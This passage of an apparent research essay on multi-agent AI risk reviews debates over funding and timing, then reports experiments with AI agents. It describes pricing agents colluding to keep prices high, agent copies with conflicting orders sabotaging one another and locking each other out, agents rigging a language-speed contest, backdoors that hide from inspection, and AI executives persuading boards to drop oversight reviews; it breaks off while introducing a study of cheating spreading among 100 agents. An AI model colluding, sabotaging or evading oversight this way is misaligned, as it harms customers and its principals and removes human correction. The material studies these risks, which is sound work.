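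The AI Futures Project's other objection is that people who are unsure about a danger often end up behaving as if they were sure of safety. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from its rapid growth, while the other thought very bad outcomes unlikely because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. The AI Futures Project thinks people who dismiss speculative risks are making the second camp's mistake. The warning is fair, but it relies on a case picked with hindsight, and the group itself mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, which came to nothing. People could also extrapolate from a count of coronavirus cases, whereas the clear growth with AI agents is in their use, which is weaker evidence of danger than growth in harm.

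*X-Risk Agnosticism*, an essay on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its future), takes a more modest position. It argues that even someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely, but is unsure, should want a non-trivial share of resources, though well short of all of them, to go into investigating it.

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* (Garfinkel, 2022) gives a reason for caution when comparing speculative risks with better-understood ones. Suppose someone first hears about several dangers and gives each a 10% chance of being a huge threat to human survival. For each danger, there is about a 90% chance that learning the truth would make her less worried. Most of the dangers that are easy to analyse will therefore drop off her list, while those that are hard to analyse will stay at 10%. She has made no mistake, since 10% is still her best estimate.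 But a field can keep looking important because nobody has resolved the uncertainty, so funders of multi-agent research should prefer projects whose results could lower their worry as well as raise it.

### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

A risk can deserve attention even if this year is a bad time to work on it. In a 2014 essay, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed when to work on reducing existential risk.

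Ord argued that people foresee the distant future poorly, a problem he called nearsightedness, so work aimed at it often turns out to be misdirected. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may learn that a different danger mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that mainstream researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, both because of nearsightedness and because later tools may make the work easier.

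Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Correcting a field's direction early saves more effort than correcting it late. A person who learns a skill sooner has longer to use it. Recruitment compounds, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least certain about this point, since examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. He found it plausible that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same effort later. He accepted that some early research on specific risks was necessary, but mainly to show whether a risk is credible and to attract serious academics.

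Ord was planning for a problem that seemed 25 to 35 years away, which left time to build a movement. The survey he used gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 according to the most prominent researchers. AI agents already interact, so today's researchers can see much of the problem more clearly, and the people they recruit have less time to recruit others. Both changes favour more direct research than Ord recommended. They apply less to the patchwork scenario, which is still about as hard to see as AI risk was in 2014.

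Cotton-Barratt supplied another reason for early direct work. A problem that arrives soon will have had few people working on it, so each of them matters more, and only people working today can help at all. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"):

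value of soon work ÷ value of later work = P × N × C

P is how likely the soon scenario is relative to the later one. N is how well people can now aim their work at the soon scenario, relative to the later one. C is how many times more work the later problem will have received by the time anyone needs the answer. It is in the formula because he assumes logarithmic returns. A few colleagues' median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work on the soon scenario is about three times as valuable, even though that scenario is less than a quarter as likely.

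His second model assumes that work done today makes all later work on the same problem grow in proportion. The urgency of the soon problem then doesn't matter, and the result depends on P and on how much work each problem has already had. Using a guess that the later problem had received three times as much work, the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the soon one. The first model's result also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The lowest guess for C was 1.4, and using it instead of 10 lowers the ratio from 3.3 to 0.46. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the soon scenarios probably deserved somewhat more attention than they were getting.

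For multi-agent risks, this reasoning gives some support to preparing for rival firms' agents to interact constantly within a few years, even for people who think a slower spread is more likely.

### A worked example

An invented example puts nearsightedness and growth into one sum. Count a unit of work done later, when the problem is clear, as worth 1. A unit of early work has only a 30% chance of staying relevant. If it does, it attracts enough later work to multiply its effect by four. Its expected value is

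0.3 × 4 = 1.2

and early work wins. If the chance of staying relevant is 20%, the expected value is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and waiting wins. The two are equal at 25%. Nobody can estimate the relevance of a research project closely enough to tell 20% from 30%, so a calculation like this can't decide the matter by itself.

The multiplier is just as uncertain. A multiplier of four means the early unit of work brings in three more, but some of the researchers who do that extra work would have done equally good work on something else. If half of the extra work is only transferred from equally good projects, the multiplier is 2.5 and the early unit is worth 0.75 even at a 30% chance of relevance. Conversely, people who join a field because of a mistaken project may stay and do something better. If one of the three extra units keeps its value even when the original work proves irrelevant, the early unit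 is worth 1.2 + 0.7, or 1.9.

### Whether agent standards will be hard to change

The example also assumes that later work arrives in time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that firms settle on conventions for their agents first, making the later work useless. The expected value of a unit of later work then falls to 0.6, and a unit of early work is worth more even if it has only a 20% chance of staying relevant. Dafoe and colleagues made this lock-in argument, and its strength depends on how hard such conventions are to change.

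Some technologies do prove hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control to illustrate how hard it is to solve coordination problems and reform slow institutions. It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous. Protocols for agents could also be hard to replace, because a firm that switches alone to a safer one may find that its agents can't communicate with those of other firms. Norms can be slow to change as well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility, and that today's standards took over a century to develop.

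Encryption is an example on the other side. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that all of it give the authorities a way in. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking and commerce. But large industries stood to gain from that change. When agents collude, the people who would gain from a new rule are scattered customers who may not know they are paying more.

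All these precedents come from other technologies. Software is easier to replace than radar, and a few large companies that control most agents might agree on a new protocol in months. The 40% chance of lock-in is therefore only a guess.

Acting early also risks lock-in, because a standard that experts write before they understand the problem will be as hard to remove as one that emerges by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can freeze business models and product categories too soon, and that software that everyone shares gives attackers a single target, as Microsoft Windows did for computer worms in the 2000s. They still favour identifying ethical issues early and developing norms and standards to shape how companies deploy AI. The fear of lock-in supports early research and revisable protocols much more strongly than it supports a mandatory standard now.

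### Whether early work will go out of date

Much early research on cooperation between AI systems used programs that learned simple games by trial and reward. These programs could behave very strangely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the well-known example of a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle the same spot, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. They think that agents built this way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

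Most current agents run on language models, which have learned from human writing before they interact with other agents and can bargain in plain English. Some older methods may not work on them. For example, a technique that changes how two programs learn from each other over thousands of rounds can do little if both models stay fixed after release.

Theory should last longer. Powell's account of why countries fight depends on what each side stands to gain and whom it can trust, so it would hold for language models as well as for governments. Skills also last, since someone who can design good experiments on one generation of agents can do it again on the next. A test written for one model is far less likely to stay useful. If it has a 5% chance of mattering in five years, it would need twenty times the effect of later work to have the same expected value. The 30% in the worked example therefore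 cannot apply to the whole field, and the case for starting now is much stronger for some projects than for others.

The most serious argument for delay is that AI may soon do much of the research itself. This is an extreme form of Ord's point about better tools. If a dollar will buy ten times as much research in a few years, a funder who can invest the money in the meantime has a good reason to wait.

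Timing still matters, because the problem may arrive before the tools do. Suppose each order is equally likely, and ignore any growth that early work produces. If the tools come first and everyone uses them, the total amount of research is ten times larger. With logarithmic returns, an early dollar is then worth 0.1, compared with 1 for a dollar spent once the tools are available. If the problem comes first, the early dollar is worth 1 and the later dollar is worth nothing. On average, the early dollar is worth 0.55 and the later one 0.5. A funder who thinks the tools will probably come first should hold off on funding anything an AI could do later, and one who thinks the problem will probably come first should spend now.

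Ord himself is unsure about the dates. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan their whole portfolio of work around that uncertainty. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably", and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

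Automated research would also leave some of the work undone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot remove outside obstacles to its own progress by improving its technical design. Safety work faces outside obstacles too. An AI system might design a protocol for honest dealing between agents in an afternoon, but competing companies would still have to agree to use it, and somebody would need access to their agents to check that it worked. Building the relationships this requires takes time however clever the researcher is, and people can begin before research is automated.

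## The objection that alignment research or markets will solve the problem anyway

Someone can accept that multi-agent risks are real and that it is not too early to act, yet see no need to fund separate work on them. If alignment researchers make every agent faithful to its principal, the agents may settle their principals' conflicts themselves. And if companies lose money when their agents deal badly with each other, they have a reason to fix the problem without help from philanthropists.

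Much of this debate took place in 2020 and 2021, in comments under two posts by Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. His main critic was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI systems on human preferences.

### Why Critch expected companies to solve alignment

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety", a 2020 report by Critch and David Krueger, relates 29 AI research directions to existential risk (CHAI, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish AI Research Considerations for Human Existential*, 2020). Critch and Krueger treat AI as something people delegate to. Most alignment research deals with one person delegating to one system, which they call the single/single case. They want more work on the multi/multi case, where many people delegate to many systems. It isn't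 clear what alignment would mean in that case, since humanity is not one agent with one set of goals.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch said he expected industry to fund and solve single/single problems, because companies need products that do what the customer wants. But failures among many parties often have no one culprit. His example is a patient who gets a huge medical bill because nobody sent in an authorisation form. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the form or warned him, so no one in particular is responsible for preventing the mistake.

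*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores research areas out of ten for how much they help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something as bad. Teaching systems what people prefer got 1, because companies already want that. Methods for holding AI systems and their developers accountable got 8. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn together, got 2. So even Critch, who argued hardest for the multi/multi case, thought one of the main kinds of existing multi-agent research did little for safety.

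He also doubted that better alignment techniques make released products safer. If a company releases a system once it is reliable enough, research that makes reliability easier to achieve mostly leads to an earlier release. Christiano thought companies were more likely to weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. In that case, making reliability easier to achieve would lead them to release systems that were somewhat slower and somewhat more reliable.

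Unlike his co-author, Krueger did not expect economic incentives to lead companies to solve the single/single problem well enough or soon enough. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that his estimate of the danger came from the same worry. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't try to do what people want at 10%, if nobody concerned about the long-term future worked to prevent it. Anyone who shares this worry has a good reason to keep adding alignment researchers, however many there already are.

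### Whether aligned agents would still fail each other

Christiano objected to Critch that a solution to the single/single problem would carry over to groups. He argued that companies and governments could use the same techniques as individuals, and that agents representing different people could take part in markets and democracies and help their principals negotiate or draft agreements. He accepted that many important problems would remain, but asked which of them needed new technical research. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought it plausible that cooperation reduces to alignment, because people with aligned AI could ask it to design AI that cooperates, but she said the question needed more research.

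Critch replied with stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is responsible. In one, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies automate their managers, then their engineers, and trade more and more with each other. Goods become very cheap and customers are delighted. Eventually even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people, and the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need. It makes little difference which company automates first, because competition pushes them all the same way.

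Christiano could not see why a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would let them die. Critch answered by describing a scenario in which company boards lose control. At first, each AI chief executive meets regularly with its board so that the board can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop holding them. Every board wishes the others would keep their meetings, but they never manage to agree to do so.

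This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been. Suppose there are two companies, A and B, with these invented payoffs (A's first, then B's):

| | B keeps reviews | B drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps reviews | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops reviews | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B keeps its reviews, company A gets a payoff of 5 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping them. If B drops its reviews, A gets 1 by dropping its own and 0 by keeping them. A's agent, asked to do what is best for A, therefore recommends dropping them whatever B does. B's agent gives the same advice, so each company gets 1 when both could have had 3 by keeping their reviews. Both agents did what they were asked, so making them more obedient would not help.

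Christiano did not accept that Critch's chief executive was aligned. He thought a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so for him the system could be aligned enough for the board to keep using it without being fully aligned. Another commenter suggested that they really disagreed about how hard the reviews are. If one team can finish a review in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned and competition causes most of the harm. If a review takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the problem is mainly misalignment.

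Christiano's argument is more convincing about this particular story, since an agent that faithfully served its board would surely mention that everyone was about to run out of oxygen. But the dilemma doesn't depend on the story. The AI assistants that book every restaurant in town can be completely honest with their owners, and each assistant's owner still gains by letting it continue.

### What a binding agreement requires

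Aligned agents could also notice the dilemma and propose a way out. Suppose A and B sign a contract with a fine of 3 for dropping reviews. If one company drops reviews while the other keeps them, it now gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by keeping them. If the other company has dropped them too, it gets 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 it would get by keeping them. Keeping reviews is now the better choice in both cases, so two self-interested agents will recommend it.

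The contract works only if someone detects breaches and collects the fine. If only half of breaches are detected, the average fine is 1.5 and breaking the contract yields 3.5, more than the 3 from keeping it. Critch pointed to smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as a technical invention that already helps people cooperate. They suit agreements about digital payments much better than agreements about whether a board really questioned its chief executive.

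If the companies expect to face the same choice repeatedly, they may both keep their reviews without a contract. Each can keep its reviews for as long as the other does, and drop them for good if the other stops. A company that drops its reviews first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With these payoffs, keeping the reviews is worthwhile as long as there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. Each company must also be able to see what the other has done.

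Kosoy suggested that agents have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if there is even a small chance that others will do the same. An agent that cooperates only with others like it loses little by waiting for them, provided it can recognise them. Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 paper on cooperative AI and is now at Google DeepMind, doubts that recognition will be easy. In a 2025 interview he pointed out that a bargainer has little reason to let its opponent inspect its inner workings. Even a bargainer that allowed inspection could hide a backdoor, a small change to the model that flips its behaviour when a trigger appears. The opponent would struggle to find it.

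Dafoe thinks cooperative AI may matter as much as aligned AI. People who would rely on alignment alone are betting on what he calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", that as AI systems advance, they will become good enough at cooperating to solve global coordination problems. He considers this possible but far from certain. Human negotiators share a biology and much of their culture, and those from democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems might have stranger goals. For example, few people would stake a whole company on a coin toss that either doubles its value or destroys it, but a system that valued every extra dollar equally would be indifferent between taking the bet and declining it.

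Critch noted that competition law may also stop rival boards from agreeing to slow down. A more capable or more faithful agent would not remove that obstacle, though it might help its principal ask the government for an exemption.

### Whether governments would step in

In the same discussion, Carl Shulman thought Critch was underrating governments. He put the annual output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. He concluded that a few governments could force a slowdown, and pointed out that they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. He expected that honest AI advisers would warn these governments in time. He also thought that reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the risk, and that aligned AI could do whatever technical work on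 cooperation was left.

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. Both figures had fallen a good deal in three years, because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss the dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

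Another commenter described how honest advice from an AI could fail. Military leaders see that their AI is better than people at many tasks and assume that it is also good at crisis bargaining. It recommends committing to instant retaliation, the other side's AI does the same, and a war begins that neither side wanted. Shulman replied that a system trusted with nuclear weapons ought to be able to forecast such a disaster. That is reasonable if leaders test this ability before relying on it, and multi-agent researchers could supply such tests.

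Christiano also thought competition would be too slow to drive out human values. He estimated that if the average party reinvests 99% of its income and another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people, the second party's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the second party's wealth grows about 6,900-fold and its share falls by only about 31%. Critch worried more about the early years of advanced AI, when companies that ignored human values might pull ahead quickly.

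Shulman's argument is strongest against the risk of extinction, which would kill leaders along with everyone else. It is much weaker against smaller harms, because a government can survive for decades while motorists pay slightly too much for petrol. The same may be true of overbooked restaurants and unfair bargains between agents.

### How Shah compared the two fields

In a 2020 commentary, Shah weighed these arguments using the three criteria behind the neglectedness argument. He thought multi-agent and other structural risks might be about as likely as misalignment to cause an existential catastrophe. Critch considered them far more likely to do so, but Shah disagreed because regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent such failures. Krueger objected that institutions were failing on climate change, and Shah granted that this counted against his argument.

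Shah estimated that people in effective altruism were putting 10 to 100 times as much effort into alignment as into structural risks. But he thought each unit of work achieved more in alignment, because it was a single technical problem while structural risks called for expertise in many fields. Under the logarithmic formula, if two problems are equally important and one gets 10 to 100 times the effort, it must also be 10 to 100 times as tractable for the next dollar to do equal good there. Shah did not put a number on tractability. He was unsure which field to recommend to someone with a technical background, and leaned towards AI governance for generalists.

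In 2021 Shah guessed that an extra technical researcher would do somewhat more good on alignment. But he told Critch that their conversations had persuaded him the answer mattered less than he had thought, because a researcher's interest in a topic probably matters more. Christiano said he was not claiming that alignment was the most important problem. He favoured improving existing institutions and was sceptical mainly of the technical fields Critch recommended. Critch wanted newcomers to consider multi/multi problems and did not want established alignment researchers to switch.

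By then Christiano, Shah and Critch disagreed less about whether groups of aligned agents could fail than about who should prevent such failures. Christiano and Shah looked mostly to institutions, while Critch expected technical research to do more. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues recommended both.

### One model's flaw, copied many times

A narrower version of the alignment objection is that many apparent group failures are one model's flaw repeated. If a thousand shopping agents run on the same model and all believe the same false advertisement, the developer can improve all of them by correcting that model. Researchers would then learn more by testing the model than by simulating all the agents together.

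This covers many cases, including agents that leak secrets to any other agent that asks, and teams whose members all repeat an error they share. It probably also covers some cases in which a monitoring agent colludes with a copy of itself.

Fixing individual models doesn't address the ambulance experiment, where only the combination of models was dangerous, or the prisoner's dilemma, where neither agent has a flaw to correct. A developer also can't repair a rival's model.

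Even where the cause is a shared flaw, the harm can depend on how many people use the same model. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that fails on 1% of days, and their customers can cope unless more than ten agents fail at once. If the agents fail independently, that happens on fewer than one day in 100 million. If they are all copies that fail together, it happens on one day in 100. Making the shared model ten times as reliable reduces this to one day in 1,000, which is still far more often than if the firms used different models that each failed independently on 1% of days.

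*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* gives an example of a war that either technical or diplomatic work could help prevent. Two countries build systems that detect attacks, and each promises to answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and starts a war. Critch accepts that engineers could make this less likely by building better detectors. The countries could also make it less likely by trusting each other more or agreeing on a way to de-escalate. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't remove the danger in his story, because they have orders to retaliate and believe the false alarm.

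### Whether the market will pay

Companies want their agents to complete transactions. A shop will lose customers if its agent forgets the terms it offered, and a marketplace will lose buyers and sellers if it cannot tell genuine agents from impostors. It is reasonable to expect companies to pay for identification, reliable messages and contracts that agents can follow, as they already pay for secure online payments. A philanthropist who funded the same work might only save those companies money.

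The market argument against multi-agent research also applies to alignment. A company loses customers when its agent ignores instructions, just as it does when the agent breaks a deal. Critch thought alignment was less neglected for this reason. Krueger's doubt, that companies may do too little or act too late, also applies to both fields.

Markets correct harm best when the people harmed can take their business elsewhere, or when the company that caused the harm has to pay for it. Price collusion is different because it benefits every company that takes part. An agent that is better at dealing with its competitors could make collusion worse, so companies might even pay for a skill that adds to the problem, for ordinary commercial reasons.

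The harm from correlated failure also falls partly on outsiders. If a firm can choose between the most popular model, which fails on 1% of days, and an unusual one that fails on 1.2%, it will sensibly choose the popular one. If all 100 firms do so, they risk failing together. No firm can remove much of that risk by switching alone, and a firm that switches bears all the harm from its extra failures.

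These are ordinary externalities, costs that people impose on others without paying for them, and governments have dealt with many such costs through liability and regulation. But Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, warned Critch that established companies often capture their regulators, who then treat them leniently and obstruct new competitors. Research on detecting collusion or measuring shared dependence would help regulators, but the companies that impose these costs have little reason to fund it.

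### Whether work on cooperation could backfire

Teaching agents to cooperate may help them escape the prisoner's dilemma, but it can also help sellers' agents keep prices high. Two sellers' agents face a very similar dilemma, since each would gain by undercutting the other and both would lose if both did. They can avoid undercutting each other with the same strategy that kept the two boards honest, which is to cooperate until the other side stops.

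Critch raised a version of this worry when he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning its low score. He thought the most useful projects were those that get independently trained agents to cooperate, because they might prevent destructive conflicts. But he feared that even these could help fleets of machines collude and gradually push people out of decisions. One of his later stories ends with three automated organisations covering the Earth with factories. They avoid war by dividing the planet between them, but their cooperation does not benefit the humans living there.

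The ability to make binding commitments, which would let A and B trust each other's promises, also makes threats credible. Suppose two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one can bind itself to taking at least $80, the other does best by accepting $20. If both bind themselves to at least $80 before learning what the other has done, they lose the option of backing down and both get nothing.

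Dafoe accepts much of this. In the 2025 interview he said that cooperation benefits the agents who take part and may harm everybody else, as when students cheat together in an exam. He called cooperative skill a dual-use capability and said that it is probably beneficial overall, but that people should question this hypothesis. He compared it to trade, which can hurt a merchant whose customers find a better supplier but has made nearly everyone richer in the long run.

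The analogy is encouraging only for people who have something to offer. Dafoe and his interviewer discussed factory farming, where humans cooperate very effectively and the animals cannot bargain. Dafoe saw it as a possible warning that people might be left behind if AI systems come to cooperate much better with each other than with humans. Humans have always been among the traders in the long record of gains from trade, so that record provides little evidence about such a case.

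Christiano made the more limited claim, with which Critch agreed, that better cooperation helps people solve their problems but also brings future problems sooner, because human activity causes most of them. He thought improving cooperation was more promising than giving people bigger brains, but less promising than helping people and institutions form more accurate beliefs.

The risk of backfiring varies widely between projects. A method that lets agents make secret agreements would help a cartel as much as it would help two companies trying to keep their reviews. A method that lets regulators and customers see what agents have agreed could still support the companies' contract, while making a cartel easier to catch. Critch proposed something similar when he argued that AI systems should be transparent and visibly fair to the rest of society, as well as loyal to their users.

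## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Researchers can test whether sellers' agents would keep prices high, and several teams have now put AI agents together in artificial markets, committees and software projects. Such an experiment supports the case for separate multi-agent work only if the group does something that tests of a single agent would not have predicted. Otherwise, ordinary safety testing would catch the problem.

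### Agents that keep prices high

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices for two competing firms. In each of the 300 rounds per run, both agents chose a price, and a formula determined how much each firm sold. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. The researchers instructed them in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling either agent that its rival was a computer.

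The study compared its results with two benchmark prices. When both firms charge the competitive price, neither can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. When both charge the monopoly price, their combined profit is as high as possible. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Over 42 runs, the agents consistently settled above the competitive price, and sometimes above the monopoly price.

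Tests of a single agent gave no warning of this. When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it found the most profitable price in all three trial runs, which a firm would take as a sign of competence. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it replied, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers". An economist might still have predicted the result, because the theory of how rivals keep prices high without talking is decades old. The experiment's new finding was that an off-the-shelf model does this quickly and without being asked, whereas older pricing algorithms need long and costly training first.

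Fish and colleagues also found part of the cause. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. Prices rose substantially. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations because it shows that the worry about price wars raises prices.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should protect profit, while another mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Agents with the undercutting reminder charged 1.69 on average, still about 15% above the competitive price, and agents without it charged more. When a firm with the reminder competed against one without it, the firm with the reminder earned more. Real firms may therefore have some reason to choose the more competitive wording, which would weaken collusion.

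In February 2026 Fish and colleagues used the instructions without the reminder to repeat the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level, so the effect had persisted through two years of AI progress.

### When collusion breaks down

A market in which both sellers are copies of one model is unusually simple. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, but varied the sellers. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and impatient agents to maximise it over a short one.

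| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm, still adapting | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
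| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Standard theory explains why patience matters. Suppose the sellers use the strategy that could keep the two company boards honest, cooperating until the other side stops. Let C be the profit per round from colluding, D the profit in the round when a seller undercuts its rival, and N the profit per round once both compete. Let δ be how much a seller values the next round's profit relative to this round's. Colluding pays if

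δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

For the two boards, the formula gives (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 50%, the chance of another round that they needed. Both sellers have to meet this condition, so one impatient seller can end the arrangement. Even a patient seller doesn't know when to retaliate if it can't see its rival's prices.

The results only partly match the theory. Three sellers charged more than two did, though they took longer to settle. When Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Their instruction was milder than telling an agent to care only about the short term, which may explain the difference. Oddly, it also made the agents' plans mention price wars 1.7 times as often.

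Keppo and colleagues checked their main findings on GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, and found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion also affected its behaviour. Such instructions are an inexpensive remedy if they work in real markets, though a regulator would probably have to require them.

More recent models may not need such tidy conditions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games among three to eight copies of Claude. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, since identical sellers in a competitive market also charge the same price. The harm to customers depends on how far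 that price is above cost.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported another case in February 2026. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted to itself that "my pricing coordination worked". This is one anecdote, but it fits the other results, and here the agent proposed an agreement outright.

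### Groups that do not use what they know

Collusion is a case of agents cooperating too well, but in other experiments the group fails because its members don't tell each other what they know, or don't listen. Anthropic tested this with a puzzle that psychologists have long used on people. Four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates. In an invented example, all four know the same three points in favour of Anna, and each also knows one different point in favour of Ben. Each agent sees Anna ahead three to one, but if they pool what they know, Ben wins four to three.

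Anthropic ran 400 such discussions for each of several Claude models and compared them with a single agent that had all the facts. The single agent was right nearly every time. Groups of most models chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts they shared favoured the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, were right about 85% of the time.

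This is one of the clearest comparisons because the same model with the same facts succeeded alone and failed as a group, so the discussion caused the failure. Using a better model removed most of the harm, but not all of it. The task was also designed so that the facts the whole group shared pointed to the wrong answer. Psychologists give people the same kind of task, and people make the same mistake. A group would do much better in an ordinary meeting where the shared facts point to the right answer.

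Making agents listen more would not be enough, because an agent that trusts every colleague would do better in the committee but worse when a colleague lies. In a related test, a Claude agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. This test needs only one real agent, so developers can look for at least some multi-agent weaknesses without running a group.

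Hammond and colleagues studied how information decays along a chain of agents. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, such as "for teenagers". After every rewrite, a fresh copy of the model answered ten factual questions about the original article, and its accuracy gradually declined. The experiment resembles a story passing between news sites, but it gives weak support to the claim that groups fail in new ways. It would need a comparison with one agent rewriting the same article again and again, which would presumably lose facts too.

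### Agents with conflicting instructions

In the experiment closest to a conflict between principals, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same Python program. Each copy had instructions to convert it to a different language, and none knew about the others. Anthropic based the set-up on something it had seen in real use and ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

All the models tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out of the system. A standard coding test would have missed this behaviour, because an agent doing the same conversion alone would have had no other agents to sabotage.

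The models differed greatly in how the fights ended. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, either ended by force or were never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents had worked out that they had conflicting orders. Some agents cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked for a human to decide.

This result supports Christiano's expectation that better agents will help settle their principals' disputes. But the 98% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because in some Mythos 5 runs the agents reached a truce only after one had locked the others out and then relented. In several other runs, the agents agreed to a contest over which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then gave up what their users had asked for, though those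 users might have preferred to be consulted. The agents were also copies of one model, and rival firms' agents may find it harder to trust each other.

### Copies that make the same choice

When agents are copies, a decision that is harmless when one makes it can be harmful when they all do. Anthropic asked a group of agents to share a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. The agents had no way to coordinate, and each started checking for an opening about 30 times a second. Together they flooded the system. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted.

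Checking often is a sensible choice for an agent that has the system to itself, so watching one agent would not reveal the danger. Running the same agent many times separately might reveal it, because a tester would see that the agent nearly always makes the same choice. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

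Similar failures occur when agents have more time to react to each other. In a 2024 study by Piatti and others, which Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared a lake for fishing, a pasture, or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. If one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

Anthropic suggests, as one remedy, a forum where agents can agree on common rules. Whether it helps depends on what else the agents share there.

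### How cheating spread through a hundred agents

In *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. An automatic checker graded the proofs. The agents had a message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every successful proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any agent that tried it would get no credit.

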